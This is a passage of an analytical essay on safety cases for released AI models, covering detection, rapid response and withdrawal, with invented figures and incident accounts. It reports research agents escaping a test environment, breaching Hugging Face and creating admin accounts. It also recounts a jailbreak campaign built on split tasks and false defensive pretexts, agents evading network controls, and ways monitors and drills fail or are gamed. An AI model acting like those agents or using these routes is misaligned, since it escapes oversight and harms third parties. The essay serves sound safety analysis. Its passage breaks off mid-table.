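4. **Capped.** The credit can remove at most half of the risk that remains after prevention.
5. **Temporary.** The credit lapses after six months without a successful drill, or as soon as the model, its safeguards, the team or the known attacks change significantly.

The cap and the six months are judgements. A cap of half is much stricter than the chemical industry's tenfold credit, which seems right for a younger field with active opponents. It also means that prevention alone must bring the risk to within twice the limit, however good the response team is. The last condition follows the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools and requires a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

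Suppose the model in the opening decision poses two threats. For each threat, the refusals and filter leave 10 units of risk, and the limit is 5. These figures are also invented.

| | Novice making a known biological weapon | Attacker using a software flaw the model has just found |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest plausible time to harm | 60 days | 6 hours |
| Longest response time allowed | 30 days | 3 hours |
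| Response time in drills | Within 30 days for 80% of the attackers detected | About 20 hours |
| Attackers detected independently of the filter | 50% | 50% |
| Credit | 40% | None |
| Residual risk | 6 | 10 |

For the biological threat, the team detects half of the attackers and stops 80% of those in time, which removes 40% of the risk. That leaves 6 units, which is above the limit of 5, so the developer can't release the model yet. It needs to improve its filter until prevention alone reduces the risk to about 8.3 units, because the same 40% credit then brings it just below 5. With no credit, prevention alone would have to reduce the risk to 5. If the drills had supported the 60% credit that the developer originally claimed, the cap would have reduced it to 50%, and the developer would have exactly met the limit.

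For the cyber threat, the team finds just as many attackers but takes about 20 hours to stop them, so it gets no credit. Hiring more reviewers probably wouldn't cut the response time to three hours. The developer could improve its blocking or limit the advanced cyber functions to a small group of verified users. If it removed those functions from the public version, it could release that version as soon as the biological filter was good enough.

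## Whether detection and response can come before the harm

A response team that needs 20 hours to act can't stop an attack that takes six hours, but it may still stop later attackers who exploit the same weakness. How much a slow team helps depends on how many attackers finish before it acts, and a short calculation can give a rough estimate.

### Response time against time to harm

Suppose somebody breaks a model's safeguards and the company repairs them R days later. An attack takes H days, counted from the attacker's first use of the broken model to damage that nobody can prevent. An attacker who starts on the day of the break finishes on day H, and one who starts a week later finishes on day H + 7. Only people who start in the first R − H days finish before the repair. If H is longer than R, nobody does. This gives:

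extra harm per failure = attempts per year × added chance of success × damage per event × (R − H)/365

with R − H set to zero whenever it would be negative.

Take 12 attempts a year, and suppose the broken safeguards add five percentage points to each attacker's chance of success. If the company responds in 30 days and the harm takes 90, there is no extra harm. If the harm takes two days, attackers have a 28-day window, and the extra harm is 12 × 0.05 × 28/365, or about 0.046 of the damage from one event. The table gives the same figure for other combinations:

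| | Harm takes 6 hours | Harm takes 2 days | Harm takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response takes 1 day | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Response takes 30 days | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Response takes 120 days | 0.197 | 0.194 | 0.049 |

The formula makes several assumptions, and most of them are optimistic:

- Attempts start evenly through the year, and news of the jailbreak attracts nobody new.
- Nobody was already partway through an attack when the safeguards broke.
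- The repair stops every attack still in progress, including those by people who have already copied the answers they need.
- The company always notices the failure.

One assumption is pessimistic, namely that every attacker has the jailbreak from the first day.

Even a late response can prevent a lot of harm. If nobody repaired the safeguards for a year, the two-day attack would cause extra harm of about 0.597, and a 30-day response prevents 92% of that. The draft rule for limited credit would still give the team no credit, because its response takes longer than the harm. The rule seems too harsh for fraud or petty hacking, where the total harm from thousands of small attacks is what matters, but it is easier to defend for catastrophic attacks. The 92% depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and when they start, while comparing R with H requires neither guess.

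An average response time can also mislead. Suppose a company takes 30 days to fix half of its failures and 150 days to fix the other half. Its average is 90 days, just fast enough for a 90-day harm, but each slow fix leaves a 60-day window. The average extra harm is about 0.049 per failure, slightly more than in the two-day example. A safety case should therefore report how long the slowest responses take.

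### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented response times come from OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a dated account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Their main route to the internet was Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Times are in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
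|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices disallowed access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders find that agents had taken it over, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
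| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server, including credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and begins containment |

The time to harm was a little over three days and the response time was about 12 days, both counted from 8 July. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

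If we count from late May instead, OpenAI had more than six weeks to act and still acted too late. This was only partly a failure of detection, because responders in June correctly traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but decided to let the test continue. Agents in the test were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

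The decision is understandable, since the test measured how well agents could hack, and some hacking was expected. But a team monitoring a released model would face the same difficulty, because security professionals use such models to look for flaws, and a real attack can look much like their work.

The repair also failed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the paths that agents had used to take over Artifactory. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt server coming online, and they later exploited other previously unknown flaws. R in the formula had therefore not ended on 6 July, because the correction wasn't effective.

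### What the replay adds

Diario TI reported that the breach began in internal tests where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI said that when it replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors running, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the actual breach. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

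That is a large improvement on 12 days, but the 12 days include a decision and the start of containment, whereas the replay ends with an alert. In June, OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach, but it didn't help.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted "more than 30 hours" from. The agents first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's credentials. The figure fits better with a second escape on the night of 9 July, when an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its test and then got past the network controls. If OpenAI meant the second escape, the published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first.

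A replay is also an easier test than a new attack. OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid them. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. Even a perfect replay would provide little evidence about monitoring customers. OpenAI can read its own agents' reasoning and pause its own experiments, whereas a customer may deliberately hide their activity, perhaps behind several accounts.

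OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If staff then followed OpenAI's rule of pausing any serious case they can't dismiss as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the pause would come about an hour after the concern surfaced. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so a pause that soon would probably have prevented the worst of the harm.

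The new rule also addresses the mistake in June, because a genuine alert should now lead to a pause even if staff consider it harmless. The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond.

### A 15-minute alert and a much slower stop

A second incident tested the new monitors on a new kind of case. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in DNS, the network's address system, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

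These figures are better evidence than the replay because the incident was real and nobody had chosen it in advance. But the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff finally shut it down by hand.

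The full response therefore took up to about 2 hours and 48 minutes, of which detection and the start of the review took only 18 minutes. A safety case that cited the 15-minute alert as the response time would understate it by a factor of about 11. The delay seems to have done little damage here, since the agent was asking a chatbot for help. A three-hour response might still have been fast enough against the attack on Hugging Face, but a faster attack could have finished by then.

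In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system meant to address the problem of slow stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". Each research job has an identity number, and the servers that run the model check with Control Room that the job may continue before they generate more output. If somebody cancels the job, the servers stop generating output for it, and this doesn't depend on the researchers' own code. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests.

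CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are only the last part of the response time. It adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system. If Control Room had existed in September and the reviewer had immediately ordered a stop, the whole response would have taken about 19 minutes. If the reviewer had hesitated for two and a half hours, the switch would have made almost no difference.

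OpenAI has also tried to remove that hesitation in one situation. When its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, they now page the security team and stop the job automatically, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This works because a research model has no legitimate reason to be on the open internet, so OpenAI can accept occasional false alarms. Such a rule would be much harder to write for paying customers, whose legitimate requests can resemble misuse.

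Stopping a model's output doesn't always stop the harm, either. In July, the agents had put a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Stopping the model would have ended the new instructions, but the script and the stolen credentials would have remained. On OpenAI's own systems, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

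Control Room covers research, and Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI serves customers from more centralised systems, which already have their own means of taking models down. The 35-second figure therefore does not measure how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a released model, and whether a stop can reach every copy is a separate question.

### Incidents that companies found late

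Agents can also go unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September, so detection alone took between one and three months. Both this incident and the September one involved OpenAI's own agents, so the company's response times have ranged from hours to months within a single year.

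A safety case could report only the September figure and be accurate. The expanded monitoring began in August, so the Medicare incident may reflect the old system more than the current one. But a company learns last about the incidents that take longest to detect, so any average calculated in September would leave out incidents from that summer that nobody had yet found and make detection look faster than it was.

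The best public example of an attack by a paying user is probably the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were doing defensive security testing.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out how large the operation was, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. Its public summary dates the campaign from detection, not from the attackers' first request, so outsiders can't calculate the response time. The response came too late for the organisations the attackers had already entered. The bans may have come in time for the others, although Anthropic couldn't easily know how many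 of the remaining attacks would have succeeded.

The ten days also show the limits of OpenAI's half-hour targets. Anthropic could act on individual accounts during those ten days, but it needed much longer than half an hour to find out which accounts belonged to the operation. Banning the first account immediately might have warned the attackers while their other accounts kept working.

OpenAI searches for misuse after release in a similar way, using AI agents and human reviewers who can combine information from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI does not appear to have published response times for this work. For the developer in the opening decision, these times matter most because its main worry is a customer with a biological weapons project.

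### Repairing a jailbreak

The 2024 rapid-response study by Peng and colleagues remains the clearest experiment on how quickly a company can repair a model after finding a jailbreak. Given one example of an attack, the best method stopped most similar and altered versions.

At the time this was good evidence that a company need not wait to see hundreds of attacks. But it gives no repair time in hours, and Anthropic's estimates range from a day to several months, depending on the weakness. No public study seems to have measured the time from a jailbreak's first successful use on a released model to a working repair.

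An imperfect repair also adds to the harm. The formula assumes that the added chance of success falls to zero on day R. If it instead falls by 93.6%, as Peng and colleagues found for altered attacks, 0.32 percentage points of the original five remain. Over the remaining 335 days, that adds about 0.035 of one event's damage, compared with 0.046 from the 30-day delay in the two-day example. This comparison is rough because a drop in the success rate of single requests may not reduce completed attacks by the same proportion. Attackers who can retry would succeed more often than this calculation implies, unless bans interrupt them.

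OpenAI's attempt to repair Artifactory is a discouraging precedent. Although the agents weren't jailbreaking a chatbot, they looked for another way in after the repair, which Peng and colleagues' static test attacks couldn't do. A fair estimate of R should include the time needed for any second and third repairs.

### Slow projects, fast attacks and missing logs

To stop a biological weapons project, a developer has to ban the attacker before they get the last answer they need from the model, because a ban can't remove answers they have already saved. The template by Clymer and colleagues allows a month for correction, which leads to no extra harm in the table's 90-day example. But 90 days is the right figure only if the attacker needs the model for that whole period.

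Suppose a project takes 90 days but needs only 40 answers. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice can use at most three answers a day, and a novice who asks at that rate has all 40 in about 13 days. Someone with a universal jailbreak could collect them in an afternoon. With a 30-day response, the extra harm per failure rises from zero to about 0.028 in the first case and 0.049 in the second. These figures may be too pessimistic, because a novice who saves all the answers at once will probably run into problems they don't cover. The police also have the rest of the 90 days to act if the company reports what it finds. Still, a safety case that compares the response time with the length of the whole project will usually overstate how much harm the response can prevent.

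Long projects do give the developer more chances to notice something suspicious. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, a first layer of probes sends suspicious activity to a more careful reviewer, along with a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, according to Diario TI. If a company did the same with customers' conversations and the probes missed an attacker completely, each exchange would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one of 40 separate exchanges would reach the reviewer is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The reviewer would still have to recognise an innocent-looking fragment as part of a weapons project.

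Cyberattacks leave less time for detection and response. In May 2026, self-spreading malicious code entered TanStack, a widely used collection of software packages. The security firm StepSecurity detected it within 20 minutes, but it still reached more than 160 packages within hours, as VentureBeat reported. The incident suggests that a quick alert can achieve little when an attack spreads automatically and many separate organisations have to respond, although it wasn't a failure of an AI company's safeguards. Even if an AI developer bans the attacker's account in that time, the code will keep spreading.

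Some cyberattacks are slower. The agents in July took more than three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and the espionage campaign was still active when Anthropic began investigating. A response that takes hours could therefore get some credit against an intrusion that unfolds in stages, but none against malicious code that spreads on its own.

Misuse is hardest to detect when it leaves no useful trace in the developer's logs. The attacker may get one crucial answer in an ordinary-looking conversation, divide the work between several companies' models, or use a service where privacy rules prevent the company from keeping records. If someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer has no logs at all. In these cases, even if the attacker's project is slow, the developer can't respond until somebody outside the company notices, which may be after the attack.

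The effect of missed failures is easy to underestimate. Suppose attackers need 13 days to collect their answers, and any failure that the company misses lasts for a year. With the same 12 attempts and five added percentage points, the average extra harm per failure would be:

| Share of failures noticed | Response time for those noticed | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 days | 0.138 |
| 80% | 7 days | 0.116 |
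| 90% | 30 days | 0.083 |

Responding within a week eliminates the harm from noticed failures but cuts total harm by only 16%. Halving the share of missed failures cuts total harm by 40%, even though the team still takes a month to respond. For a threat like this, a developer who can fund only one improvement should usually choose detecting more failures, even though a faster response is easier to measure and announce.

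## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

Clymer and colleagues assume in their template that a developer can still withdraw a model if it can't fix a jailbreak. Withdrawal only works if the developer can reach every copy and is willing to cut off its own customers.

### From one blocked user to full removal

Withdrawal doesn't have to mean switching everything off. *Deployment Corrections*, written in 2023 by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine. The last column here is a rough judgement of what each would cost honest customers:

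| Restriction | Examples | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block a group, or admit only approved customers | Nothing, unless the company shuts them out by mistake |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Speed |
| On abilities or features | Filter answers, switch off customers' further training of the model | One function |
| On uses | Bar high-stakes applications, cut the model off from outside tools | Some products built on the model |
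| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power, delete it | Everything |

A safety case that relies on withdrawal should specify which kind, because a company might switch off a feature within an hour but hesitate for weeks over a shutdown.

The paper divides the process into four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer identifies likely threats, chooses what will trigger a restriction, decides who has the authority to order it, and arranges fallbacks for customers.
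2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass worrying cases to the decision-makers.
3. **Execution.** Somebody orders the restriction, engineers apply it, and the company tells customers and regulators.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The company repairs the model, restores the service and reviews what went wrong.

Preparation matters most to a release decision, because the developer can finish it before release and show the results to a reviewer. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company discovers that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company already has a plan for this kind of misuse, so it quickly limits prompts for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. The limit stays in place for several months while the company finds the culprits.

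### Where the model runs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. The UK AI Security Institute writes that a company deploying a model with closed weights fully controls the points of access. But that company isn't always the developer. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

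On 13 October 2026, a House of Commons committee questioned AI companies about safety. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that the company would treat a warning from the security services or the AI Security Institute as a top priority, and could halt deployment of a model it controlled. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both said their ability to switch a model off depends on who provides it, and Duff Gordon said OpenAI doesn't always control models that others make available, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

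Neither man claimed that a cloud company would refuse to help. Still, a developer that has to ask another company to act can't promise a response time on its own. The credit for a withdrawal plan should therefore depend on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the developer can stop | Credit the plan could support |
|---|---|---|
| Only on servers the developer controls | All new answers | As much as drills support |
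| Also on other companies' clouds | Its own service at once, the rest when the hosts act | Some, if contracts oblige the hosts to act and joint drills show how fast they do |
| On a thief's computers | Its own service, but not the thief's copy | None against the thief |
| Anywhere, because the developer published the weights | Its own service and its own downloads | None |

When several hosts serve a model, the response time should be that of the slowest host. Suppose the developer can cut off its own service in an hour, but one host needs three days. Even if that host handles only 5% of the traffic, an attacker with a universal jailbreak can open an account there, so stopping the other 95% of the traffic within an hour doesn't remove 95% of the danger.

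Stolen weights add a risk that no withdrawal plan can reduce. In the invented figures from the opening decision, the unprotected model causes 100 units of expected harm a year. A 2% chance that someone would steal the weights and publish them at the start of the year would add about 2 units, against a limit of 5. A thief who kept the copy private would probably add less, because fewer people could misuse it.

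A theft can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which one company's model weights leak and people use the model to develop attacks on a second company's filters. The first company can't recall its model, but the second can still take its own off the market.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) agrees with the Berkeley researchers that developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. *Deployment Corrections* leaves out open models because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. In the opening decision, a developer that planned to publish the weights would have to bring the risk below 5 units without counting withdrawal. The model's refusals and filter would also count for much less, because users could remove them.

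### A rollback and a reversal

OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 gives an idea of how long it takes to replace a widely used model. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good and trial users liked the update.

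Users complained widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's sycophancy was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The response took roughly four days from the end of the rollout.

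Those 24 hours are a better guide to how long withdrawing a released model would take than Control Room's 35 seconds. A full shutdown might be quicker than a rollback, since nobody has to keep a replacement running. The scale was realistic, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But the episode is weak evidence that a developer would be willing to withdraw a model, because OpenAI had an earlier version ready and many customers wanted the update gone.

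In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users objected. It had been available there for over a year, and the objections show how attached people can become to a particular model, even when the company offers newer ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o as a product change, not in response to danger, so the episode doesn't show that the company would reverse a safety decision under pressure.

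### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports, The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

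The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific reasons in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

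The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer that wants to restrict some users quickly has to build the necessary identity checks in advance.

On the day the order arrived, Anthropic announced that it was complying, though it did not say when the last customer lost access. The suspension seems to have covered the cloud hosts too, since the company later said it would "re-enable" access there. Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day, with the cloud hosts to follow. According to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

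Anthropic disputed the grounds throughout. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small. The government's decision to lift the controls after the repair is consistent with either side's account.

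The case shows that a developer can take a major model offline quickly when the law requires it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the developer would do so voluntarily. In October, Booth-Smith promised that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. In June, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, which the company found unconvincing. If Anthropic had been free to apply the October promise, it would probably have kept Fable 5 online.

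Perhaps that would have been the right decision, but a safety case can't give much credit to a promise that takes effect only once the developer agrees that there is a problem. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon also cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as a sign of its seriousness. But holding back an unreleased model doesn't cut off any customers, as withdrawing a released one would.

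### The cost of dependence

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. Even so, the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* warned that the withdrawal might unsettle firms that relied on AI tools, and advised them not to depend on a single model for anything critical. Losing a model after a year of use would do customers more harm, because they would have built products on it and perhaps given up older systems.

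*Deployment Corrections* sorts the disincentives to act into two groups, harm to the company and coordination problems. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. In some industries it could lead to deaths. The company also loses money and reputation, and careful companies fall behind if they withdraw models while careless ones don't.

Some invented numbers show how this delays a decision. Suppose a warning, if true, means $5 billion of damage that withdrawal would prevent, and the developer would bear $1 billion of this through lawsuits and lost business. A developer that considered only its own finances would act once the chance that the warning was true exceeded the cost of withdrawal divided by $1 billion:

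| Situation | Cost of withdrawal | Chance needed before the developer acts | Chance needed if it bore all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after release | $50 million | 5% | 1% |
| After a year | $500 million | 50% | 10% |
| After a year, with a good fallback | $100 million | 10% | 2% |

After a year, this developer would leave the model online until the warning was at least 50% likely to be true. The time spent gathering that evidence counts towards the response time, so a drill in the first month could suggest a faster response than the company would manage later. Real managers also care about the victims, so a 50% threshold is probably too high for most of them, but the cost would still push any manager to wait for more evidence.

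Withdrawing a model also harms people other than its developer. Suspending Mythos 5 took it away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their software. Governments also worry about depending on foreign technology. A second Commons committee cited the US restrictions as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

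### Making a stop easier to order

A fallback model makes a withdrawal less disruptive because customers can keep working. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, and since July the company has sent requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But a fallback may have the same problem as the model it replaces. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so customers who switched to it kept the ability that had apparently worried the government. *Deployment Corrections* allows for withdrawing earlier versions too when it isn't clear that going back to them would solve the problem.

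The paper also recommends that developers agree with customers in advance that restrictions are allowed. A contract could permit suspension without notice, require hosts to act within a stated time, and require customers in areas such as emergency services to keep a backup system ready. Such terms would remove some legal excuses for delay and give a reviewer something to check before release, but they wouldn't stop customers from leaving.

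Triggers chosen in advance address the manager's hesitation more directly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends setting thresholds for corrections and supporting them with continuous logging and monitoring. A trigger can be automatic, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, or it can be a signal for a named person to act. Automatic triggers suit fast failures, but a false alarm would disconnect every user.

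Anthropic is drafting a severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and this score could become a trigger for withdrawing a model. The score is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start applying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't mention withdrawal in that promise. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a trigger meant to prevent such harm would have to apply earlier.

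No outside authority in Britain can currently order a company to stop deploying a model. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, told MPs that it can't prevent a company from releasing a model that the institute considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, among ten gaps in the country's rules. The committee wants a regulator that could suspend services whose risks the provider can't control, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reported.

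A British order might protect only people in Britain, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The Fable 5 order had the opposite problem, because its rule about nationality also cut off American customers. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That argument sounds self-interested, but it is a fair warning about false alarms. Companies might also become less willing to report jailbreaks if every report could take a model offline for weeks.

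### What withdrawal leaves behind

Like a ban, withdrawal can't take back answers that attackers have saved. In the earlier example, a novice collects 40 answers in about 13 days. If novices start at an even rate and the developer withdraws the model 30 days after a jailbreak appears, those who started in the first 17 days, or about 57% of those who have started, will already have the 40 answers they need. Withdrawal still stops the rest and anyone who would have started later.

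Withdrawing a model doesn't stop code that is already running, such as the script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers. A developer that withdraws its model during a cyberattack therefore has to warn the victims too, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

This makes stored conversations part of the withdrawal plan. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If it keeps the data for only 30 days and attackers hide a jailbreak for 70, about 40 days of evidence will be gone by the time anyone investigates. Anthropic could still shut the model down that day, but it might never learn what the first attackers had obtained.

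## How the controls could be tested, and how the tests could be gamed

The government order against Claude Fable 5 happened to test how fast Anthropic could take a model offline. A developer that wants credit for its response time on release day has to run a drill beforehand. Without one, the response time is only a promise, like the one-month correction in the template by Clymer and colleagues.

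The AI Security Institute proposes a five-step process in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute suggests also naming the attackers and the assumptions in the first step. For the opening decision, the requirement might be that the team will find and ban at least 40% of novices seeking a known biological weapon before they get the last answer they need. That requirement is specific enough that a test could show the developer had failed to meet it, unlike a promise to "monitor for misuse".

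The institute suggests using attacks by hired testers, runs on existing datasets, and automated attacks as evidence. It wants outsiders either to gather this evidence or to check what the developer gathered. These methods work well for testing a filter, but running a fixed set of requests can't show whether anyone answers an alert overnight. Tests of post-deployment controls therefore have to include the staff.

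### Staging the emergency

To test monitoring, an independent red team (testers who play the attackers) can open ordinary accounts and behave like the people named in the requirement, for as long as a real project would take. The red team knows which events it created, so it can count the ones the monitors missed, which nobody can do with real traffic. The monitoring staff shouldn't know that a test is running. An event should count as detected only when a person recognises it and acts on it, not when software raises a flag.

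The test also has to run at normal volume with normal staffing, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted event. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, producing 10,000 false alerts. If reviewers can check only 2,000 alerts a day, chosen at random, they will catch only about 19% of planted events even if the monitor flags 95% of them.

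The equivalent test for rapid response is to time the repair of a weakness that the repair team has never seen. Outside testers find the weakness and keep it secret. The clock starts when they first use it and stops when it no longer works. They also hold back some variations, to check that the team has fixed more than the example it saw, and then spend another week looking for a way round the repair. If they find one, the clock starts running again. The testers should also measure how many harmless requests the repaired filter refuses, since blocking nearly everything is a quick but useless repair.

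Unfinished repairs have to count too. If eight of ten repairs take five days each and the other two are still unfinished after 60 days, the average for finished repairs is five days. A safety case that reported only this average would leave out the two weaknesses that stayed open longest.

Withdrawal is the hardest control to test, because a realistic test harms customers. Engineers can test the switch in parts, for example by cutting off one cloud host for ten minutes. If OpenAI's Control Room, which stops research models, fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again, and OpenAI continually looks for models running outside it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An auditor could check the first feature by switching off Control Room in a test environment, and the second by starting an unregistered job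 and seeing how long it lasts.

The decision to withdraw is harder to test than the switch, because a manager who knows the emergency is an exercise can order a shutdown without losing any revenue. In a better drill, the warning would arrive through the usual channels and the manager wouldn't know it was planted. If the manager ordered a withdrawal, the product would really go offline for an hour before the organisers revealed the drill. The company would lose only an hour's revenue, but the manager would have made the decision expecting to lose far more. The board would have to approve this in advance and exempt customers such as hospitals. The company couldn't repeat the drill often, because managers might start to dismiss real warnings as drills.

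Real stops also provide some evidence. The Insider reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after the incident on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. The eleven-day pause was costly, but it affected OpenAI's own research rather than paying customers.

### How many successes are enough

If a monitor misses 5% of planted events, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A monitor that does catch 59 in a row therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take 299 catches in a row. In general, when miss rates are small, *n* catches in a row support a rate below about 3/*n*.

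The same calculation works for repairs and withdrawals, if a success means that the whole response finished within its deadline:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
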